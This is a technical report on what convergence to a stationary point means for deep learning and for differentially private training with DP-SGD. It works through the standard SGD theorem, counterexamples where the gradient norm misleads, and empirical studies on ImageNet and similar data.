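# Does Convergence to a Stationary Point Matter for Deep Learning, and for Differentially Private Training?

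## The loss, the gradient and private training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it makes small errors on a set of training examples. The training loss is a single number that measures those errors. Its gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. In optimisation theory, training usually counts as successful when the gradient shrinks towards zero, that is, when the weights approach a stationary point, where the gradient is exactly zero.

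Large networks can stay far from any stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, used one of the most popular recipes to train ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In each phase of the recipe, the loss levelled off while the length of the gradient stayed roughly unchanged. The run had therefore not converged to a stationary point, even though training looked finished from the loss.

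Convergence to a stationary point is an especially important question for differentially private training, which limits what a finished model can reveal about any one person's data. The standard method, DP-SGD, shortens long gradients and adds random noise. Both changes can keep the weights away from a stationary point for reasons that don't apply to ordinary training.

### Losses, gradients and optimisers

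Write θ for all the weights together and ℓ(θ; x) for the loss on a single example x. The training loss over N examples is the average

L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ(θ; x₁) + … + ℓ(θ; x_N)].

The gradient of this average, ∇L(θ), is the full-batch gradient, and its length is the gradient norm. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), a step against the gradient, where the learning rate η scales the step.

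Computing one exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset, which can contain millions of examples, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. At every step, SGD draws a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch, and uses the average gradient on that sample as an estimate of the exact gradient. An epoch is the number of steps it takes to process N examples. Most recipes also change the learning rate on a schedule, with large steps early for fast progress and small steps later so that the weights can settle. Zhang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs.

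Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, which pulls them towards zero. Normalisation layers steady training by rescaling the signals that pass through a network to a standard size. If this rescaling keeps the network's output the same when the weights shrink, then shrinking them always lowers the total loss, because it reduces the penalty. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that a loss of this sort has no stationary point.

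Many practitioners, especially those who train language models, use Adam instead of plain SGD. Adam steps along a running average of recent gradients (momentum) rather than the latest gradient, and it scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate operation.

None of these methods aims at a zero gradient for its own sake. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes training as the search for weights with "an acceptably small loss" and adds that in practice one seldom expects to reach the exact minimum. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* distinguishes optimisation, which tries to make an objective small, from deep learning, which tries to find a suitable model from a finite amount of data, and notes that a model can fit its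 training examples well yet do worse on new ones. A small gradient is thus a clue to the training loss, which is itself a clue to what a user wants, good performance on new data.

Theorists study how fast the gradient norm falls because no general method can efficiently find the lowest value of an arbitrary complicated loss. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) noted in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* that such work centres on convergence proofs, under assumptions that researchers choose partly for analytical convenience.

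### What differential privacy promises

Language models can memorise passages of their training data and reproduce them word for word, personal details included. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect what comes out of a computation. Let M be a randomised procedure, here a whole training run whose output is the trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

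Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped. Together, the two bounds make it hard for an observer who has only the model to tell whether a particular record was in the data.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1% when a certain record is absent. With ε = 0.1, the record's presence can raise that to about 1.1%, and with ε = 2 to about 7.4%. With ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the inequality sets no useful upper limit on this outcome's probability. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide by researchers at Google, wrote that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. δ (delta) allows the guarantee set by ε alone to fail with a small probability. Abadi and colleagues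 advised keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google released in 2025, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model answers much as though it had never trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it (Sinha and McKenna, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The guarantee is therefore weaker for a person who has written many sequences than for any one sequence, and Sinha and McKenna considered user-level privacy a better choice where developers can match data to users.

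### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD builds this guarantee into training, one step at a time. Abadi and colleagues gave the method its familiar form:

1. Draw a random batch of about B examples, including each training example independently with the same probability.
2. For each example i in the batch, compute the per-example gradient gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ).
3. Clip it: multiply gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length and C is the clipping threshold.
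4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by B.
5. Move the weights against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

Ten years later *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has essentially the same recipe.

Private training clips each example's gradient before adding noise because the noise has to be large enough to hide any one example, and no one knows in advance how long a gradient can get. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough. Ordinary training often uses clipping too, to limit occasional huge steps, but there it usually suffices to clip the average once. This would work badly for privacy because a single extreme example could still reverse the clipped average, a change of up to 2C. With per-example clipping, the same example can change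 the average by at most C/B.

Take a network with only two weights, a batch of three examples and a clipping threshold of C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipping factor | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0, −2.4) | 2.4 | 0.417 | (0, −1) |

Without clipping, the average gradient would be (1.1, 0.4). The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, −0.6) and average to (0.3, −0.2). With a noise multiplier σ of 1, the noise on each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the draw is (−0.6, 0.9). The noisy sum is then (0.3, 0.3), and dividing by three gives (0.1, 0.1). If the weights start at (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.5, they move to (1.95, 0.95). Plain SGD would have moved them to (1.45, 0.8).

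Clipping turned the average gradient from (1.1, 0.4) into (0.3, −0.2), reversing the sign of the second coordinate, and it would do so every time the step was repeated. The gap between the clipped average and the true one is the clipping bias. The noise then turned (0.3, −0.2) into (0.1, 0.1). Another draw would have given a different result, and the effect of the noise on the gradient averages to zero over many draws.

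Each training step adds to the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues developed a way to bound this total much more tightly than earlier methods. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their method gives ε of about 1.26, while the best general theorem at the time gave 9.34. They also proved that, within a certain range of settings, it is enough for σ to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Training four times as long for the same ε therefore takes roughly twice the noise. Because every further step requires more noise or a weaker guarantee, a private run that has not settled can't simply continue as an ordinary run can.

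The optimiser in step 5 need not be SGD, because the privacy guarantee holds for any method that uses the data only through the noisy gradient. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Adam this way in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* and called it DP-Adam. *DP-SelFT* (2026), on the private fine-tuning of language models, describes DP-AdamW, which keeps the clipping and noise and adds momentum and adaptive learning rates.

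### The noise-batch ratio

The noise multiplier σ determines the privacy of a step, but it is a poor guide to how well the step will train the network, because dividing by B shrinks the noise along with the sum. McKenna and colleagues therefore worked with the noise-batch ratio σ/B, which is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient, in units of the clipping threshold. In the example above the ratio is 1/3, so the noise is about as large as the clipped average and the step is mostly random. With 3,000 examples in the same proportions and the same σ, the ratio would be 1/3,000, and the step would follow the clipped average (0.3, −0.2) almost exactly. It would still not follow the unclipped average (1.1, 0.4), because a larger batch reduces the noise but not the clipping bias.

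Real private training relies on this effect. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, for 100,000 steps. The noise-batch ratio is therefore about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, well inside the range from 2⁻⁶ to 2⁻²³ that McKenna and colleagues had tested on smaller models. This ratio measures the noise on a single weight, relative to the clipping threshold. Independent noise on d coordinates has a total length of about √d times the noise on each, so over a billion weights it comes to roughly 4% of the threshold. The averaged gradient to which the noise is added is at most as long as the threshold, and shorter when the examples' gradients point in different directions.

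Batches of that size require a lot of compute. VaultGemma's developers used 2,048 chips and had to combine 64 rounds of gradients for each update. A larger batch also includes each record more often, which uses up privacy faster. Still, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats the common view that DP-SGD's usefulness for language models depends on very large batches.

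McKenna and colleagues assumed that batch size and privacy affect the loss mainly through the noise-batch ratio, because earlier work had found that privacy noise outweighs the randomness from minibatch sampling in most practical settings. This simplification worked for VaultGemma, whose final loss was within 1% of the prediction from a scaling law based on the ratio, model size and number of steps.

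### Why private training raises the question sharply

At a stationary point, the per-example gradients sum to zero, but the individual gradients need not be zero. Clipping shortens the long gradients and leaves the short ones unchanged, so the clipped gradients may no longer sum to zero, and the next step can move the weights away from the point that theory treats as the goal. The noise added for privacy also moves the weights. It does not shrink as the gradient does, so even where the clipped gradients sum to zero, the next update is a random step.

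Privacy also visibly reduces performance. VaultGemma scored 39.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of about the same size, scored 61.0. The two models were also trained on different data, and no exactly matched non-private model exists, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Even so, anyone who proposes a new private method has reason to show that it loses as little performance as possible. Trying several methods on the sensitive data itself takes computing time and can weaken the privacy guarantee.

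A convergence proof seems to offer some assurance before training. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) showed in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* that clipping can stop SGD from reaching a stationary point, and proved a convergence guarantee for DP-SGD that is strongest when the per-example gradients are spread nearly symmetrically around their average. Ponomareva and colleagues devoted a section of a guide meant largely for practitioners to the convergence of DP-SGD and its variants. How much assurance such a proof gives depends on what it means by "convergence", and on whether the gradient norm is informative about a network like the ResNet-101 above, whose loss settled without the network reaching a stationary point.

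## What it can mean for training to converge

A training run produces a sequence of weights θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, one setting per step. Each setting has a loss, a gradient norm and a score on new data, and any of these can settle while the others keep changing. A claim that training converges is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity settles. This report uses f for the training loss because theorists reserve L for a constant that comes up below.

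### Minima, saddle points and stationary points

A global minimum is a setting θ* with f(θ*) ≤ f(θ) for every other θ. A local minimum has to satisfy the inequality only for θ within some small distance of θ*. A stationary point is a setting θ with ∇f(θ) = 0.

Every local minimum of a differentiable loss is a stationary point, because if the gradient were non-zero, a small enough step against it would lower the loss. But not every stationary point is a local minimum. For example, the surface f(x, y) = x² − y² has zero gradient at the origin, but it falls in both directions along the y-axis. The origin is a saddle point, which *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) defines as a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

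Second derivatives can rule out many saddle points. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along particular directions. A second-order stationary point has zero gradient and no negative curvature, which excludes the saddle above, where the curvature along y is −2. This condition does not exclude every saddle. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, gives the example f(x) = x³, which has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0 but keeps decreasing to the left. The second-derivative test guarantees a local minimum only if the curvature is strictly positive in every direction.

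Numerical methods rarely reach a gradient of exactly zero, so theorems allow a tolerance. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a point is approximately stationary if its gradient norm is at most a chosen tolerance, and stationary if that tolerance is zero. Most papers call the tolerance ε, but this report uses τ because ε already stands for the privacy guarantee. The approximate version of a second-order stationary point also allows slightly negative curvature.

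All these distinctions disappear when the loss is convex, because every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex.

### What can settle during a run

| What settles | Exact meaning |
|---|---|
| The weights | The distance between θₜ and some fixed setting goes to zero |
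| The gradient norm | ‖∇f(θₜ)‖ goes to zero |
| The loss | f(θₜ) approaches a fixed number |
| The time-averaged loss | The average of f(θ₀), …, f(θₜ) approaches a fixed number |
| The distribution of the weights | The probability distribution of θₜ, over the randomness of the run, approaches a fixed distribution |
| Test performance | The score on examples outside the training set approaches a fixed number |

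Training a network with a single weight w and loss f(w) = w²/2 can converge in some of these senses and not in others. The gradient is w, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 2 replaces w with w − 2w = −w at each step. Starting from 1, the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The loss is 0.5 at every step, so it has converged, but the weight has not, and the gradient norm stays at 1. If a fair coin toss decides whether the run starts at 1 or −1, the distribution of the weight is also the same at every step (an invariant measure), even though the weight keeps alternating.

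On a less symmetrical surface the loss itself can alternate, say between 0.2 and 0.6, while its running average settles at 0.4. This difference affects the training curves practitioners see. Zhang and colleagues computed the training loss of their image classifier in two ways. They averaged the minibatch losses over each epoch while the weights changed, which is the common method, and they also evaluated the whole dataset at the weights reached at the end of each epoch. The averaged curve was much smoother. A smooth curve from the common method is therefore evidence that the time-averaged loss has settled, but weaker evidence about the loss at any single step.

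Convergence in distribution can also apply to what a network computes instead of to its weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that certain quantities computed from the learned function can converge in distribution from any starting point, although the weights do not converge. It also notes that a network's weights usually have many possible invariant distributions, so runs from different starting points can settle into different ones.

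With a constant learning rate, convergence of the weights is nearly the strongest of the six meanings, because each step of gradient descent has length η‖∇f(θₜ)‖ and the weights can't converge unless the gradient goes to zero. With a shrinking learning rate, they can. For example, suppose we minimize w²/2 again, starting at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 and halving the rate after every step. The learning rates add up to only 0.2, and the weight converges to about 0.81, which is not a stationary point because the gradient there is also 0.81. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, points out that the learning rates in the usual training scripts, which cut the rate by a constant factor at set intervals, also have a finite sum, whereas the convergence theorems assume an infinite one.

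Test performance need not follow the training loss, and a model's predictions can keep changing while its score stays steady. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers whose accuracy was fairly stable but whose predictions on individual images varied a lot.

### The standard theorem

The standard guarantee for SGD, which bounds the gradient norm, goes back to Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, who did without the convexity that earlier proofs had needed. It rests on these assumptions:

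- The loss never goes below some number f*.
- The loss is L-smooth: ‖∇f(θ′) − ∇f(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖ for any two settings, so the gradient can't change faster than L times the distance moved.
- The minibatch gradient gₜ is correct on average, and its mean squared distance from the full-batch gradient is at most s², the gradient noise variance.
- The learning rate η is at most 1/L.

The proof follows the loss through one step and then adds up the steps.

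1. Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above a straight-line forecast. For a move from θ to θ′, with angle brackets for the inner product,

   f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The last term appears because the slope can exceed its starting value by at most L times the distance covered so far. Over a move of length d, these excesses add up to at most Ld²/2.

2. An SGD step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ. Substituting it gives

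   f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f(θₜ) − η⟨∇f(θₜ), gₜ⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖gₜ‖².

3. Now average over the random choice of minibatch. Because gₜ is correct on average, the inner product becomes ‖∇f(θₜ)‖². The average of ‖gₜ‖² is at most ‖∇f(θₜ)‖² + s². Writing E for the average,

   E f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ E f(θₜ) − (η − Lη²/2) E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² + Lη²s²/2.

4. Since η ≤ 1/L, the factor η − Lη²/2 is at least η/2, and so

   (η/2) E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ E f(θₜ) − E f(θₜ₊₁) + Lη²s²/2.

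5. Add this up over T steps. On the right, each loss value cancels against the next, which leaves the first minus the last. The last is at least f*, so

   (η/2) · [sum of E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² over T steps] ≤ f(θ₀) − f* + TLη²s²/2.

6. Dividing by ηT/2 gives the theorem:

   average of E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2(f(θ₀) − f*)/(ηT) + Lηs².

The first term arises because the loss can fall by at most f(θ₀) − f*. Each step with a large gradient uses up some of that distance, so there can't be many such steps. The second term comes from the noise. It does not depend on T, so for a fixed learning rate it sets an error floor, a level below which the guarantee does not go however long the run.

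Suppose f(θ₀) − f* = 2, L = 10 and s² = 1. With η = 0.01 and T = 100,000, the bound is 0.004 + 0.1 = 0.104, or a typical gradient norm of about 0.32. The noise term contributes 0.1 of this, so training ten times longer at the same learning rate lowers the bound only to 0.1004. Cutting η to 0.001 and raising T to 1,000,000 gives 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.014, or a typical gradient norm of about 0.12, so ten times as much computation reduces the guaranteed gradient norm by a factor of less than three.

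The floor comes from SGD itself, and it appears even on the parabola f(w) = 5w², whose curvature is 10. With η = 0.01 and the same noise, SGD settles into a state where the average squared gradient is about 0.053, roughly half the theorem's bound of 0.1. In that state, the noise pushes the weight away from the minimum as fast as the gradient pulls it back.

Larger minibatches reduce s², and smaller learning rates reduce the whole noise term. If T is fixed in advance, the best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the bound then falls in proportion to 1/√T. Because the bound is on the squared gradient norm, halving the gradient norm takes sixteen times as many steps. Drori and Shamir (2019) proved in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD cannot improve on this rate unless several extra assumptions hold together. One of their results applies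 even to convex quadratic losses with Gaussian noise. Private training adds noise to s², and clipping breaks the assumption that gₜ is correct on average, so its guarantees take a different form.

Papers also differ in what they average. *In-Expectation Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) notes that the classical criterion for SGD is the average of the squared gradient norms, whereas work on normalised SGD and on adaptive methods such as Adam commonly uses the average of the norms. The second criterion is easier to satisfy. If the gradient norm is zero at 99 steps and 10 at one step, the average norm is 0.1, but the average squared norm is 1.

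### What the theorem leaves out

The bound applies to an average over all T steps, but users normally keep only the final weights. Ghadimi and Lan output the weights from a randomly chosen step so that the bound applies to the output in expectation, though few practitioners do this.

A better proof can't close the gap between the average and the last step. Drori and Shamir showed that, without a limit on the number of weights, no finite number of steps guarantees a small gradient at the last step, or at any other output that is a fixed continuous function of the run, such as the average of the weights over all steps. Their example is an S-shaped curve in one dimension. It is flat at −1/2 to the left of −1, flat at 1/2 to the right of 1, and has slope 1 at the centre. A run that starts far to the left or far to the right has zero gradient and stays where it is. The end point depends continuously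 on the starting point, so some starting point in between leads to an end point of exactly zero, where the curve is steepest. From that starting point, gradient descent moves slowly off the upper plateau for most of its steps and reaches the steep part just as the run ends. The average gradient is small, as the theorem guarantees, but the final gradient is 1. This is a worst case, and the starting point has to be chosen for the particular number of steps. Real runs may do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

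The theorem also gives almost no information about the loss. The term f(θ₀) − f* is the most the loss could fall, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will fall that far. A saddle point or a poor local minimum satisfies the bound as well as a global minimum does. Without noise, the proof shows that the loss never rises, but with noise, the summed inequality in the first example above shows only that the expected final loss is at most f(θ₀) + 50. The loss in that example started just 2 above its lowest value.

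In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show that gradient descent with exact gradients converges in stronger senses under stronger assumptions about the loss. With smoothness alone, the gradient norm goes to zero. If the loss is also convex and has a minimum, the gap between the loss and that minimum, f(θₜ) − f*, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. To show that the weights themselves converge, they use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that ½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*) everywhere, for some μ > 0. Under this condition, the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, and both the loss and the weights converge exponentially fast. Some non-convex functions satisfy the condition, such as x² + 3sin²(x), but Bandeira and colleagues call it a strong assumption that problems in data science often don't meet.

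The theorem does not cover test performance either, because the proof doesn't involve new data. If every minibatch consists of examples the run has not used before, however, gₜ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new data, and the theorem applies to that loss instead. Even then, it only bounds a gradient and doesn't show how good the model's answers are.

### Why theorists settled for stationary points

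An alternative is to guarantee that training reaches the global minimum. Such guarantees exist for convex losses. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that many non-convex problems are NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an efficient method for them and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For some, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard.

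The lowest value of the loss might lie in a small pit that cannot be detected from points outside it. A method that learns about the loss only by evaluating it and its gradient at particular points therefore has to search everywhere. Bandeira and colleagues note, in another context, that a grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs 100 points to cover a unit interval but 10¹⁰ to cover a five-dimensional cube. At 100 points per dimension, a network with a million weights would need 10 to the power of two million points.

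The standard theorem avoids this problem because the number of weights affects it only through L and s². It is therefore one of the few guarantees that can be informative about very large models. The stationarity condition is also easy to state and check. *Asymptotic Analysis of Gradient Mapping-type Stationarity Measure* (2026) justifies the gradient norm as the standard measure for smooth losses on the grounds that a zero gradient is necessary for a local minimum. It adds that the choice of measure guides the design of algorithms and their stopping rules.

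For a smooth loss with exact gradients, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/τ² to reach a gradient norm below τ. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no deterministic gradient-based method can improve on that rate in general. For convex losses, the number of steps falls to roughly 1/τ.

Gruntkowska and colleagues consider it misdirected to focus on proving convergence to stationary points, because the loss can be arbitrarily bad even where the gradient is small. Their own theorem guarantees an exact global minimum, under a condition on the shape of the loss that allows some bad local minima. Each step of their method finds the lowest point within a fixed distance of the current weights. They acknowledge that this can be as hard as the original problem and don't present the method as a practical algorithm. Stationarity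 therefore remains the guarantee that ordinary gradient methods can offer.

### Where the gradient norm misleads

How good a proxy the gradient norm is for low loss depends on the shape of the loss function. For example, f(x) = x²/(1 + x²) has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and approaches 1 far away. At x = 100 the gradient is about 0.000002, small enough to pass almost any test of approximate stationarity, but the loss is 0.9999, nearly the worst possible. The function's only exact stationary point is the global minimum, so the problem comes entirely from the test's tolerance for small nonzero gradients. Gradient descent would eventually reach the minimum, but from x = 100 it would need about 25 million steps to get close, even with a learning rate of 0.5, the largest that the standard theorem allows here.

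Now take f(x) = 5000x² at x = 0.001, a thousandth of a unit from the global minimum. The gradient is 10, five million times larger than in the previous example, but the loss is only 0.005. For a parabola with curvature h, the loss exceeds its minimum by the squared gradient divided by 2h. Here that is 100/20,000, so a gradient of 10 leaves little loss to remove when the curvature is 10,000. The gradient also depends on the units of the weight. If we write x = u/100, the function becomes u²/2 and the point becomes u = 0.1, where the loss is still 0.005 but the gradient is 0.1. The point therefore meets a threshold such as "gradient norm below 0.5" when the weight is written as u but not when it is written as x.

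The parabola satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with μ = 10,000, so a small gradient guarantees a small loss. The function x²/(1 + x²) does not satisfy it for any positive μ, because far from the centre its gradient approaches zero while its loss stays near 1.

#### Losses with no minimum to reach

A third problem arises with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. For a model with one weight w that classifies a single example correctly when w is positive, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). Its gradient, −1/(1 + e^w), approaches zero as w grows but never equals it. The loss therefore has approximate stationary points for every τ > 0 but no exact one. Gradient descent increases the weight forever, but more and more slowly. With a learning rate of 1, a million steps bring it to only about 14. The loss and the gradient norm converge to zero, but the weight does not converge. The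 same happens in ordinary logistic regression whenever a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

A network's predictions can settle even if its weights grow without limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved this in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* for a broad class of homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Networks built from linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, where ReLU is the function max(0, z), are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) and no skip connections (paths that carry a signal around a layer). The proof covers two-class problems and an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The analysis starts once the total loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example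 correctly. From then on, the direction of the weights, θₜ/‖θₜ‖, converges, even though their length ‖θₜ‖ goes to infinity.

Classification depends only on the direction of the weights, because scaling up all the weights of a homogeneous network changes the size of its output but not the sign. The margins, which measure how clearly the network classifies each example after dividing out the length of the weights, converge too. The result also needs a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation. Without it, the weights may never settle on a direction, as happens on one smooth homogeneous function where they spiral outwards.

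Ji and Telgarsky tested the result on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled images. The margins converged for a homogeneous network and for DenseNet, whose skip connections and biases put it outside the theorem. Both experiments used SGD with ordinary steps, so margins seem to converge in more cases than the theorem covers. This convergence depends on the network classifying the training data perfectly.

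#### Layers whose scale does not matter

Conversely, normalisation layers let the gradient norm change while the network's outputs stay the same. If such a layer cancels the length of the weights feeding into it, then f(cθ) = f(θ) for every c > 0, where θ now stands for those weights. Differentiating with respect to θ gives c∇f(cθ) = ∇f(θ). Shrinking the weights tenfold (c = 0.1) therefore multiplies the gradient by ten and leaves the loss unchanged.

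A two-weight example is f(a, b) = b²/(a² + b²). At (1, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), with a length of about 0.71. At (0.1, 0.1) the loss is still 0.5, but the gradient is (−5, 5), with a length of about 7.1. Inflating these weights could make any network of this kind look approximately stationary without changing its predictions. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which pushes the gradient norm up. Gruntkowska and colleagues mention a similar explanation for gradient norms that rise late in training.

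For such layers, a fairer measure is the gradient norm times the norm of the weights, which is 1 at both points in the example. Curvature is even more sensitive to scale than the gradient is, since shrinking the weights tenfold multiplies the curvature by a hundred. So no single L holds for all settings of the weights, and the standard theorem does not apply unless something keeps the weights away from zero.

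### Networks with kinks

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input is 0, so the loss of a ReLU network has kinks where no gradient exists. Bandeira and colleagues describe smoothness as a mild assumption that many network losses satisfy locally. Kumar disagrees, because the minima of ReLU networks often lie at the kinks.

The function f(x) = |x| shows how the gradient norm can stay large near a minimum. Its minimum is at x = 0, and its gradient is 1 or −1 everywhere else. At x = 0.000001 the loss is practically zero, but the gradient norm is still 1. A training run will almost never land exactly on the kink, so the measured gradient almost never becomes small, and gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps jumping from one side to the other. *StoSignSGD* (2026) states the general result that, for non-smooth losses, no method that uses only gradients can guarantee reaching a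 point with a small gradient norm, or even getting near one, in finite time.

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the zero-gradient condition. A common one uses the Clarke subdifferential, the set of limits of gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. A point is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. At the origin, the set is the interval from −1 to 1 for both |x| and −|x|, so the origin is Clarke stationary for both functions. But it is a minimum of |x| and a peak of −|x|, which gradient descent would leave at once. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer directional stationarity, which requires that the loss does not initially fall in any direction. Of these two points, only the minimum of |x| meets this requirement. Wu and colleagues worked out the condition for networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, where it also identifies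 the kinks at which gradient descent stalls.

Both definitions identify the right point, but they don't count points close to it as nearly stationary. A relaxed definition does. In the version that *StoSignSGD* uses, one chooses points around x whose average is x, averages the gradients at those points, and adds a penalty for their distance from x. Near the kink of |x|, at x = 0.001, one can choose the points 0.003 and −0.001. Their gradients, 1 and −1, cancel, and the penalty is tiny, so x counts as nearly stationary. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) uses a similar relaxed measure, and handles losses with kinks by replacing the loss at each point with its average over a small surrounding ball. This averaged loss has a gradient everywhere. Guarantees of this kind are weaker than a bound on the gradient at the actual weights, which can still be large when the average gradient around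 them is small.

How much the kinks matter depends on the network. Kumar trained image classifiers of two depths with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. The loss fell faster with GELU, especially in the deeper network, but this difference disappeared when the networks used batch normalisation, a common type of normalisation layer. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, commonly use smooth functions such as GELU, so for them the missing gradients are less of a problem than the size of L.

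## Whether neural networks reach stationary points

In principle, a network can have a low loss and a large gradient, or its weights can keep changing after its loss has settled. Researchers have looked for both in real networks, at first by tracking the weights and later by measuring the gradient.

### Weights that keep moving

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained networks with 819,557 weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and saved the weights at regular intervals over 200 epochs. The networks reached zero error by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving afterwards, although researchers at the time often described trained networks as stuck in a local minimum. Lipton also trained five copies of one network on the same digits in different orders, and their weights ended far apart. This happened even when the copies shared their first ten epochs of training,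 which had already reduced the error to around 1%.

Lipton concluded that the weights were crossing a wide, flat region of the loss and had not arrived at a stationary point. The experiment shows that the weights didn't settle, but not that the gradient was large. In a flat region the gradient is close to zero everywhere, so moving weights can pass through one approximate stationary point after another. Lipton also trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. Both can move the weights even when no errors remain to correct.

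Lipton suggested that the weights might settle at a stationary point on harder data, where a network can't reach arbitrarily low loss. Later gradient measurements on such data are mostly evidence against this.

### ImageNet and Transformer-XL

Zhang and colleagues tracked four quantities while training ResNet-101 on ImageNet: the training loss, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the noise. They defined the noise as the typical distance between a per-example gradient and the full-batch gradient. Exact values would have required a pass over the whole dataset at every measurement, so they estimated each quantity from a random sample of about 160,000 images. The sharpness estimates varied so much on ImageNet that Zhang and colleagues drew few conclusions from them.

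The noise rose during training under the three-phase schedule described earlier, where the loss levelled off but the gradient norm stayed roughly flat. The standard theorem assumes a fixed bound on the noise throughout the run, so a bound that fits the early epochs may be too low for the later ones.

A gradient norm has no natural scale, so it isn't obvious whether a given value is large. Zhang and colleagues estimated a gradient norm of 0.70 at one setting of the weights, where the loss was about 2.4. If the steps were small enough for the loss to follow its slope, each step would lower the loss by about η‖∇f‖² on average, where η is the learning rate. Even at 0.001, the lowest learning rate in the schedule, that is about 0.0005 per step. An epoch of ImageNet takes about 5,000 steps with the customary 256 images per batch, so the loss would fall by about 2.4 in a single epoch, to about zero.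 The real loss levels off instead, so something else, such as curvature, must cancel most of this predicted decrease.

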